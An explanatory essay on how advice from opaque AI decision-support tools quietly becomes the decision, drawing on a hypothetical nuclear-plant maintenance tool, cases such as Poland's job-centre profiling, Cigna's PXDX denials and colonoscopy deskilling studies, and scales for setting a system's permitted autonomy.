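# Informal delegation of decisions to opaque AI models, and how to specify the intended level of autonomy

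## Decision support, autonomy and opaque models

A decision-support system gives a person a score, forecast or recommendation, and the person then decides. Radiologists use such systems when they read mammograms, and police officers use them when they judge whether a suspect is likely to reoffend. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) contrasts an AI system that assesses a customer's credit for a bank employee, who then decides on the loan, with a spam filter, which removes messages without human involvement.

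Informal delegation happens when a system's recommendations come to determine decisions without anyone authorising the change. At a loan desk, for example, an employee may still sign every loan but, through habit and circumstance, sign according to the system's score. The system then has de facto autonomy, although a person is formally the decider. Little looks different from outside, since the same people sign the same forms as before.

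The word "decide" is contentious when applied to software. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, hold that machines execute processes and cannot, strictly speaking, decide or choose anything. The practical problem remains either way, because a loan can still depend on a number that software produced.

### A maintenance tool at a power plant

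In a hypothetical case, a machine-learning model at a nuclear power plant takes in sensor readings and repair records from the steam turbine and recommends which maintenance jobs the plant can postpone. An engineer looks at each recommendation, and the plant postpones no job without the engineer's approval. The engineer is the reviewer, the person whose task is to check the output before it takes effect. The tool has no connection to the reactor's controls or safety systems.

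Three nuclear regulators, Canada's CNSC, the UK's ONR and the US NRC, describe a similar tool in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They place it among systems whose failure has little or no direct effect on safety, but show how it can still raise risk. Less maintenance can mean more spurious turbine trips, in which the turbine shuts down automatically without good cause. The reactor then loses its usual outlet for heat, which can lead to a reactor trip, the rapid shutdown of the chain reaction. No safety system has to fail for this to happen, but the reactor protection system has to act more often, and the regulators regard avoiding undue stress on that system as a key safety principle.

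The case is close to what the industry is considering. An expert panel chose targeted plant maintenance as one of two applications for regulators to explore with industry, according to World Nuclear News's *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports only limited examples of AI in operation at nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety-related functions, so most of what researchers know about how people work with such tools comes from other fields.

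### What a system may do with a decision

The plant could have given its software any of four roles. The software could supply information, showing a bearing's vibration readings and repair history on one screen and leaving the decision to the engineer. It could recommend that the job wait until the autumn outage. It could act after approval, so that the engineer's click changes the schedule directly. Or it could act alone and leave the engineer a log.

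In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK nuclear regulator, predictive maintenance counts as advice, and advice is much harder to check than information. An engineer can compare a displayed vibration reading with the instrument it came from, but has no instrument to confirm that maintenance on a bearing can wait until autumn.

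Adelard's category of advice covers both software that only recommends an action and software that acts once a person approves. The two look almost the same on an organisation chart because a person agrees to the action in both, but they differ in who carries it out. If the software only recommends moving a job, somebody has to open the schedule to move it and may notice that work on the same pump has already been postponed twice. They lose that chance if the software moves the job as soon as they click to approve.

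A system with a human in the loop acts only with a person's approval, while a system with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and can intervene. If the person does nothing, for example because the engineer responsible for moving jobs is ill, no jobs move under the first arrangement and all of them move under the second. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance but not individual cases.

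Adelard thinks having a human in the loop is the most realistic arrangement for most nuclear uses. But its definition requires a human to mediate "all or key decisions", so a plant could send only the expensive jobs to the engineer and still describe the whole arrangement as having a human in the loop. Readers therefore need to know which decisions the phrase covers.

Being in the loop also doesn't guarantee that a person can do anything useful. Wood and Rebera point out that people may understand the system poorly, be unable to follow every step, or be too slow, as any human would be in high-frequency trading. They may also be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it themselves.

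"Autonomy" causes more confusion than either phrase, partly because writers use it in two senses. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish autonomy from automation. An automated system performs a specific task by rules that engineers set in advance. Their example is the reactor protection system, which starts up when a measurement passes a set limit. An autonomous system can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. By this definition, a protection system that shuts down a reactor without human involvement is automated but not autonomous.

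Wood and Rebera define an autonomous system as one that carries out tasks that normally require human judgement, without human input or oversight at the time. Their definition concerns who has a say when a system's behaviour takes effect, while the regulators' concerns how the system comes by that behaviour. The maintenance model fits only the regulators' definition, because it produces answers for combinations of readings that no programmer foresaw but, on paper, is not allowed to act by itself. A system's intended autonomy level is a written statement of what it may decide or do without a new human decision, and for this tool the statement would be very short. Published scales of autonomy grade such permissions in steps.

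### Models that nobody can follow

Wood and Rebera call a system opaque when users and even developers have no reliable way to see how it gets from a given input to a given output. According to the three regulators, reactor operators can memorise their plant's logic circuits, readily see when a circuit is misbehaving, and check one instrument against another. Operators cannot do anything comparable with many modern AI systems.

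Wood and Rebera build on a point from Jenna Burrell's 2016 work on opacity, that opacity can depend on the user as well as the machine. A model is opaque in practice when someone else could understand it but the user cannot. The user may lack the training, which Burrell calls technical illiteracy. Even an expert may be unable to understand a model because it has too many weights and connections for anyone to work through, or because its developers retrain it every few weeks and any careful review describes a version no longer in use. Contracts can add to the difficulty, and ONR notes that intellectual property issues may arise when a plant wants evidence about a component from an outside vendor.

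A model is opaque in principle when no human, whether developer or user, can understand it. Wood and Rebera give several possible causes. The mathematics or natural laws behind the system may not yet be known. Its layers may have no meaning that people can identify. Or the system may be allowed to rewrite its own program while running, so that nobody can later be certain which code ran. They exempt hand-written rule systems and some small learned models, but argue that virtually every machine-learning system with a large training dataset is opaque in principle in core aspects of its training and functioning.

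Their claim about opacity in principle is the bolder one, but its boundary is uncertain. If the opacity is partly due to mathematics that people do not know yet, some models that now count as opaque in principle could become understandable.

The distinction matters when someone proposes a remedy. A statistics course might help the maintenance engineer understand a small regression model, but not a large neural network whose workings its own developers cannot trace. When approving a recommendation, though, the engineer is in much the same position with either model, and sees a job number, the word "postpone", and perhaps a confidence figure. Adelard warns that such figures are approximations at best and that nobody should interpret them as probabilities.

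### The formal role and the actual one

A system's actual role depends on what people do with its output, and can differ from the formal role described in its documents. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, explains that if an operator accepts an output primarily because an automated system produced it, the process becomes in effect equivalent to an automated one. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation".

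One of its examples is HART, a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. EDPS presents this as a classic case of deference to a machine. Frequent agreement alone doesn't establish deference, since officers who checked every case carefully would also often agree with a tool that was usually right.

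Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland's public employment offices sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support each received. Client advisers had the authority to change a classification, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from using it. Advisers under these managers had little or no practical power to override the algorithm, regardless of its quality.

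Opacity widens the gap even where no manager interferes. To reject a recommendation, a reviewer needs to find either a flaw in the model's reasoning, such as treating a newly fitted bearing as if it were the old one, or independent evidence that the conclusion is wrong. An opaque model hides its reasoning, including any flaws. The engineer can still collect independent evidence, but that means pulling the vibration history, the oil analysis and the last inspection report, which is roughly the work the engineer did before the plant had the tool. A reviewer without the "time, context or skills" for that work (*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*) may rubber-stamp what the algorithm has prepared.

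People can still check the output of some opaque models. Wood and Rebera imagine a security service whose opaque camera system flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human reviews the footage, sees no weapon, and stops the error there. The reviewer doesn't need the model's reasons, because the footage shows whether the person is armed. The maintenance engineer has no such check. Whether a bearing can safely wait depends on how it holds up over the next six months, so the engineer can't tell a wrong recommendation from a right one on the day it arrives. Opacity therefore does the most damage when the reviewer also has no quick way to check the output.

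The three regulators expect some users to distrust an AI system and second-guess everything it produces, and others to trust it completely, so that "human verification is effectively bypassed". Users who distrust the tool waste the money the plant spent on it, but they still make the decisions that the documents assign to them. If they trust it completely, the tool makes those decisions in practice, even though the documents still look correct.

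### Why the difference matters for safety

A plant that puts an advisory tool into service relies on an argument that the tool is safe enough. Adelard explains that this argument cannot rest on the model alone. An AI model's output often jumps unexpectedly as the input changes, so testers cannot infer how it will behave on inputs between those they tried, and there are far too many inputs to try them all. The argument therefore has to rest mainly on the wider system around the model, which for an advisory tool includes a person who checks the advice. Once that person stops checking, part of the argument is false, but nothing has prompted anyone to redo it.

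Suppose, for illustration, that the model wrongly recommends postponement in 20 of every 1,000 cases and the engineer catches 15 of these errors. The other five take effect. In general, if the model's error rate is *e* and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors, the rate of errors that take effect is *e*(1 − *c*). If the engineer stops catching errors, *c* falls to zero and all 20 take effect, four times as many as before. The model's accuracy stays the same, so staff who monitor only that will see no change.

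Risk grades depend on the same assumption. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) rates the relative risk of advisory systems as low, systems with limited control as medium, and fully autonomous systems as high. Adelard adds that an advisory system could still pose a high risk if it misled operators about critical plant operations. If a plant's engineer approves everything the system recommends, the plant has done the assurance work for an advisory system but is using it more like a controller. EDPS also warns that organisations sometimes give thorough testing a low priority because they assume human checks will catch any problems, so the system may have been tested less for that reason too.

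Errors of this sort can stay hidden for a long time. Adelard's route map has a category for failures that are plausible but wrong, which are likely to go unnoticed until other plant systems are affected. A wrongly postponed job appears in the schedule alongside jobs that could wait, and the first visible sign of the mistake may be a turbine trip.

Investigators will later find the engineer's approval on file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition relevant to how much weight that approval deserves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed this condition, which they call tracing, in 2018 for autonomous weapons. It requires that a system's behaviour can be followed back to a human who understood it and could influence it. An engineer who could have refused the postponement but had no way of knowing why the model recommended it meets only half of that condition.

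## How advice from a model becomes the decision

People can informally delegate decisions to a system without being careless. When reviewers stop checking its recommendations, it is often because they have a long queue or because the system was right every time they checked. Researchers commonly call the result automation bias and divide it into errors of commission, where someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

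At the power plant, the engineer makes an error of commission by agreeing to postpone work on a bearing that is about to fail. The engineer also used to read the whole repair log every week but now reads only about the jobs on the tool's list, and so could make an error of omission by missing a leaking seal that is in the log but not on the list. Omissions are harder to trace because there is no bad recommendation for investigators to find.

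The reviewer's own bias is only part of the problem. *How Context Matters*, a study of the algorithm in Poland's job centres, traces the quality of caseworkers' oversight to policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology. A careful reviewer can end up approving everything if those conditions are bad enough.

### Accepting is easier than changing

Before the plant had its tool, the engineer formed a view by working through the evidence. Now the engineer starts with the tool's recommendation to postpone and looks for a reason to object. If none comes to mind quickly, the recommendation stands. The software can make acceptance more likely, for instance by requiring one click to accept and a page of text to refuse.

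The Polish job centres had roughly that arrangement. Their tool assigned each unemployed person to one of three profiles based on the answers to 24 questions. About a third were in the third profile, and local centres offered them little support, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite a 2015 ministry figure showing that counsellors changed the tool's result in only 0.58% of cases. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a result at least once, so about half of them knew how to override the tool and had been willing to do it.

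Paperwork explains part of this. Counsellors could accept a profile without doing anything more, but to change it they had to type a justification, and the software warned them that it recorded all such changes. The ministry could inspect these changes. Counsellors were also short of time. In 2014 each had an average of 234 unemployed people to look after, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. By 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less.

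The 0.58% doesn't by itself show that counsellors deferred to the tool. As with the police tool HART, frequent agreement may only mean that the tool was usually right, and the figure doesn't show how many of the unchanged profiles were wrong. Counsellors also had a good deal of influence before any profile appeared, because they entered the answers to 16 of the 24 questions, and a count of overrides leaves out most of that influence. The 22 listed reasons why someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" for homeless people whose main problem was the lack of an address. Some staff made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

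Offices also used the same software differently, under the same formal rules. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer was "the ultimate decision-maker", while elsewhere staff treated its result as one part of a broader diagnosis. The government decided to abolish the system after the Constitutional Court ruled against its legal basis.

### The personal risk of an override

Polish staff also feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned an override. Their fear makes sense, because overriding a tool is harder to defend afterwards than following it.

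Suppose the tool recommends a postponement, but the engineer at the plant rejects it and a crew opens the bearing. If the bearing is in good condition, the engineer has wasted the crew's day and everyone knows it. If it is slightly worn, nobody can say for certain whether it would have lasted until autumn, so even a correct override may never be recognized as correct. If the engineer instead approves the postponement and the bearing fails, the engineer can point out that the tool recommended it and that any colleague would have done the same. Following the tool is therefore usually safer for the engineer's career, even in some cases where overriding it would be better for the plant.

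Green (2022) argues that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms let agencies and vendors shirk accountability for the harm the algorithms do. If Green is right, a reviewer's signature can shield an organisation from blame even if the reviewer checked nothing, so the organisation has less reason to find out whether the reviewer checked.

### A good record makes checking look wasteful

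The model described earlier wrongly recommends postponement in 20 of every 1,000 cases, and an engineer catches 15 of those errors. If each check takes 20 minutes, 1,000 checks take about 333 hours, or 22 hours for every error caught. A manager may well question whether this is a good use of the engineer's time. That depends on the cost of a missed error, and a turbine trip may cost far more than 22 hours of an engineer's time. But weekly timesheets show the hours spent checking, while there is no record of the trips that checking prevented.

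The record also becomes less trustworthy as checking declines. A plant learns about most wrong recommendations because the engineer catches them, so with *e* and *c* as before, it sees errors at a rate of *ec*. If the engineer relaxes and *c* falls from 0.75 to 0.25, the visible errors fall from 15 per 1,000 to 5. The tool now looks three times as reliable, although only the engineer's checking has changed. The improved record then seems to justify even less checking, and any breakdowns that would reveal the missed errors may be months away.

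Some deference is still reasonable. Suppose the tool is right in 98% of cases and the engineer, working alone, in 90%, and that their mistakes are independent. They then disagree in 11.6% of all cases, made up of 9.8% where the tool is right and 1.8% where the engineer is. The tool is therefore right in about 84% of disagreements, and an engineer who knows nothing else about the case should side with it.

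When an engineer always accepts the tool's recommendations, the plant gets the same decisions it would get without a reviewer. Review is worthwhile when the engineer has information that the tool lacks, for example that a technician replaced the vibration sensor last week.

Not every loss of independence is bad. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) suggest in *Autonomy by Design* that programmers who become less able to write code unaided may lose nothing that matters, provided they produce better code with an assistant than they did alone. They worry much more about people whose job is to make judgements.

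### Seconds per case

Reviewers can also stop checking because they have too many cases. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records of Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through a system called PXDX, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months.

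PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, compares each claim with a list of the conditions for which Cigna accepts a given test or treatment. Where the two don't match, the software marks the claim for denial, and a company doctor signs the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..." Many states require an insurer's doctors to review claims before the insurer rejects them on medical grounds. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared their PXDX cases.

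Nobody slowed down because reviewing each denial was expensive. An ordinary denial, which a nurse screened and a doctor reviewed, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. Refusing them became profitable only because doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the files. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that manually reviewing every rejection would be an "administrative hassle" and would require hiring many more doctors.

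Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to describe PXDX as letting doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews take place after treatment and so do not deny anyone care, but declined to give further details. ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved, so a denial rate can't be calculated from the 300,000 denials. The total also doesn't show how many denials were wrong, and appeals wouldn't show this either, since Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor who did appeal, got a $350 blood test paid for after an outside reviewer found it medically necessary.

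The case differs from the plant's in two ways. PXDX is a list of rules that anyone at Cigna could have read, which shows that people can stop checking even a transparent system. Cigna's executives also planned the arrangement, and their lawyers approved it. Unlike the Polish counsellors, who drifted into accepting results, Cigna's managers designed a process in which accepting them was the only practical option.

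Much more serious allegations concern the Israeli army's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza. In April 2024 +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence sources, reported that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The sources said the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war, although it was known to be wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held for everyone it marked, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

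Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the machine had chosen someone. A source quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) said that reviewers normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the person was male. That check could catch a woman marked in error, but not a man with no connection to Hamas. Common Dreams quotes a source, B., who recalled that officers did checks "at first", which suggests that the review became less thorough over time.

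The army rejects this account. IDF (2024, updated October 2026) calls it "completely false" that such systems select targets autonomously or that the army uses them to strike unlawfully. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and says an entry in it cannot by itself make someone a target. The army's procedures require a trained analyst to identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it before a commander decides whether to strike.

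The IDF mainly describes what its procedures require, while +972's sources describe what officers did in a particular period. An army could have such procedures while its officers spent 20 seconds on a target. The IDF gives no figures for how long analysts took or how often they rejected a suggestion, which would be the most helpful evidence. +972's sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their accounts. Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when and where the army used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the army opens its systems to inspection. The 20-second figure is therefore testimony, which is weaker evidence than Cigna's own spreadsheets.

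### Nothing to argue with

Even with more time, reviewers would have to find grounds for disagreeing. If a colleague says that a bearing can wait because vibration has been steady since June, the engineer can reply that someone moved the sensor in June. When an opaque tool recommends the same delay, the engineer has no stated reason to rebut.

Buijsman and colleagues think the problem is wider than missing explanations, because most tools give some sign when they are failing and AI systems usually don't. A damaged shovel looks and feels wrong, and radiologists learn to notice when a patient's movement or breathing has spoiled an MRI scan. People use a familiar tool without thinking about it until such a sign makes them stop and examine it. AI systems become less reliable on inputs unlike their training data, but the user often cannot tell which inputs those are, and a model can be badly wrong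 while reporting high confidence.

Reviewers have only general claims about reliability to go on. Knowing that the tool is right 98% of the time doesn't help the engineer decide whether it is wrong about this bearing. Buijsman and colleagues trace both excessive distrust and excessive trust to this lack of information about individual cases.

The burden of proof also falls, wrongly, on the person who disagrees with the model. In Poland, counsellors had to give written reasons for changing a profile, while the tool gave none for its result. The tool simply assigned each answer a set score, but the labour ministry refused to disclose the scoring rules until an administrative court ruled against it in 2016. A counsellor who felt that a profile was wrong had to set an impression from a five-minute interview against a calculation that officials had presented as objective. Explanations of the output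 bring their own problems, though they may seem the obvious remedy.

### New uses that nobody reviews

A system can also gain influence because people use it for more things. The plant might introduce its tool for turbine bearings, and a year later somebody adds the cooling-water pumps because the data are already there. Each addition is small. The engineer's job description stays the same, and nobody asks whether the arguments for using the tool on bearings also hold for pumps.

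Cigna made one such addition to its PXDX list in 2014. At the time, the company paid every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system, which can reveal nerve damage from diabetes, without looking at the patient's file. Officials estimated that adding the test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million. Their presentation acknowledged that this would "create a negative customer experience", but Cigna still added the test. As far as the presentation shows, officials considered money and customers' reactions, but not whether a doctor could still exercise judgement over the additional denials. That question is easy to skip when a system is already in use.

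General-purpose assistants make this sort of growth even easier, since a worker can give them a new task without asking anyone. The Decoder reports on a survey of professionals by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in which 65% described AI's role in their work as augmentation, meaning that person and machine work together, and 35% as automation. Anthropic's earlier analysis of actual Claude use had put augmentation at only 47%. The gap doesn't prove that anyone misjudged their own work, because the respondents and the users were not the same people and some users may rework an answer after copying it out of the chat, but it is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people whether they are still in charge.

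In software development the division is clearer. Anthropic finds from usage data on its coding agent, Claude Code, that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. Most users presumably want that, but some decisions about how to build a product, such as where to store customers' data, can matter as much as which feature to add.

### Losing the skill to disagree

A reviewer who has time, good grounds and a supportive manager still needs to know enough to recognise a bad recommendation. Losing that knowledge, or confidence in it, makes an override less likely. Buijsman and colleagues write that long use of a tool can cause either loss. Financial professionals in one study reported losing knowledge of their customer data and procedures, and researchers have found that doctors who relied on diagnostic systems kept their knowledge but lost confidence in it.

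The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which doctors find at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the screen. Because the centres were in a trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

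The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

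Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. Someone who compared only the days with and without AI after AI was introduced would conclude that it had raised detection by about 3 points, although doctors using AI found no more than they had before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI for this reason.

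It is less clear that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room to take more patients off their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors might have found less, and the additional patients might have had fewer adenomas. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had initially been highest, as one would expect if the early figures were partly luck. The researchers acknowledge all of this, and had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, who sees several reasons to be cautious about attributing the fall to AI alone.

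"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word, since it would be odd for doctors with decades of practice to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. If they are right, the doctors still had the skill but had stopped applying it fully, which is close to an error of omission that persists when the AI is off.

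A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Study and group | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
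|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the Norwegian trial, only the inexperienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement with AI. Neither group's performance differed significantly between the first and last phases, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest decline. The inexperienced doctors' last phase also came well over a year after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some decline.

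Pedersen and colleagues think the difference in timing may explain the conflict with the Polish result. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, so the effect may fade once the tool is gone. The measures also differed. In Poland, detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, hardly changed. If the Polish doctors were mostly missing small growths, a count limited to polyps of at least 5 millimetres might not have shown the change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review from October 2026, found direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill after exposure to AI in only one study, the Polish one.

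The Polish pattern, if it is real, is the more worrying for the power plant, because the engineer will have to judge the tool's recommendations while still using it. Skill that returned only after the plant removed the tool would come too late to help. Some future reviewers will have no earlier skill to recover. An engineer who joins the plant after the tool arrives may never have decided alone whether a bearing can wait. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which students gave good feedback on each other's work with an AI's help, then wrote shorter and more generic comments once the researchers took it away.

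## Choosing how much the system may decide

A plant has more control over its software's permissions than over its reviewers' habits. Someone has to set those permissions before the engineer sees any recommendations. Researchers have been grading such permissions since the 1970s, using scales that measure different things.

### Ten levels and four functions

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles, with their mechanical arms and sensors, from a distance. They proposed ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. In the wording that later researchers made standard, the levels run roughly like this:

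| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
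| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The middle levels matter most for a reviewer. At level 4 the computer can only suggest an action. At level 5 it can also carry out the suggestion if the reviewer approves (human in the loop). At level 6 it acts automatically unless the reviewer vetoes the action within a limited time (human on the loop).

The scale suits a single decision better than a whole system, because most systems do several things at once. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore sets a separate level for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The maintenance tool is near the top of the scale for the first two, because it collects and analyses sensor readings by itself. It is near the middle for selecting a decision, because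 it suggests one option, and at the bottom for carrying it out, because it does not change the schedule.

To choose levels of automation, Parasuraman and colleagues first consider how automation affects people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. They then consider the system's reliability and the consequences of its errors. Automation changes the work it leaves to people, and a level that suits an engineer in the tool's first month may not suit the same engineer two years later.

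The choice also doesn't have to be a single level of autonomy. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes how a designer can recommend a range, with a minimum and a maximum. The minimum would be fairly high for the tool's analysis, since no engineer can read every sensor trace from a turbine by hand. The maximum matters more for the tool's decisions.

### Scales for reactors and software agents

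The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which covers 2023 to 2027, has a shorter scale. Level 0 means no AI. At level 1, "insight", a machine assists human decisions in ways that would not affect the plant's safety, security or control. At level 2, "collaboration", its recommendations could affect these, and a person vets and carries out each one. At level 3, "operation", algorithms make decisions and run operations under human oversight. At level 4, they do so without relying on human oversight. The Commission calls the levels notional and expects that higher ones may need more scrutiny.

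The five levels are easy to remember, but they combine the stakes with the person's role, and both change between level 1 and level 2. The same turbine tool, with the same users, is at level 1 if the plant considers its effect on safety too indirect to count, and at level 2 if the plant counts the reactor trips that a neglected turbine can cause.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a scale for software agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps using tools such as a web browser. The user's role defines each level. The paper illustrates the levels with the same model, tools and request, which is to research the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

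A user who acts as an operator plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant leaves the planning and research to the agent, which asks for guidance along the way. The consultant can request changes but may be unable to make them directly. The agent contacts an approver only when it needs something like a password or a sign-off. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

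### What a system can do and what it may do

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before each action, or let a modest one run unattended on a small, well-defined task. This distinction is easy to overlook when software improves. If an update raises the maintenance tool's accuracy from 98% to 99%, someone at the plant must still decide whether the tool may change the schedule.

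The proposed test for autonomy again blurs the distinction between how independently an agent is designed to run and how reliably it succeeds. Testers would first run the agent alone, then add more human help each round until it succeeded often enough. They would assign its autonomy level according to how much help it had needed. An unreliable agent that runs unattended could fail the first round and so receive a lower level than its design gives it.

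In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) grade what a system can do separately from what it may do, for the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work. Reviewers first grade the system's capability from C1 to C5, and this grade caps its permission, which ranges from A1 to A5. At A1 the system performs single tasks when a person calls it. At A2 it advises, at A3 it acts under supervision, at A4 it pursues a goal within limits that people set beforehand, and at A5 it runs operations under standing policies. Reviewers then judge whether the risk is acceptable, and choose a lower permission if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the system before deploying it.

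ExxonMobil has deployed two systems below their caps. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could do the whole job alone (A4), but an unsupervised repair could corrupt data that other systems use, so the company supervises it (A3). Staff can compare its results with reliable records and reverse its repairs. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act under supervision, but the company restricts it to advice (A2). Staff have no independent record to check its conclusions against, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well.

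ExxonMobil chose the advisory level for the field reports partly because the outputs are hard to verify, but this also makes errors hard for a human reviewer to catch. That weakens the argument by Zheng and colleagues that an error at this level is a flawed recommendation, which a reviewer can catch. ExxonMobil tries to compensate with rule-based tools and physics calculations that constrain the model's reasoning. It is unclear whether this is enough, since Zheng and colleagues leave the evaluation of their framework across applications to future work.

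Zheng and colleagues' cap, which gives a system with little ability to reason no permission beyond A1, is also doubtful. A reactor protection system follows fixed rules and can't plan, yet it shuts down a reactor without asking anyone. Engineers allow this because its task is narrow and they can analyse how it behaves. A cap makes more sense for open-ended work, where a system that can't plan would soon do damage if it acted alone. Zheng and colleagues partly concede the point by saying that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly limited scope.

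The reach of an agent's actions is also separate from its permission to act alone. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rate reach, which they call agency, on its own five-level scale. At the lowest level, an agent can only work with text that someone gives it. The next levels add using safe local tools, then reading outside sources, then making changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft. At the highest level, it can make payments or submit final filings. An agent that scans new legislation day and night and posts summaries has a lot of autonomy but little reach, while one that sends official notices only when an official tells it to has the reverse. Safin and Balta consider both workable, and think an agent with a lot of both autonomy and reach is the hardest to justify.

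Read-only access would prevent the maintenance tool from changing the schedule directly. But if an engineer copies every recommendation into the schedule, the tool's output still determines what is scheduled.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveys software that helps keep online services running. It defines a system's authority as the strongest thing the system does without a new human decision. The survey classifies 22 systems that use language models by what each did when its developers evaluated it, not by what they planned for it later. Fourteen only gave advice. Six could choose their own diagnostic queries but could not change anything. Two could make changes within tight limits, but neither had evidence from a controlled comparison in live use.

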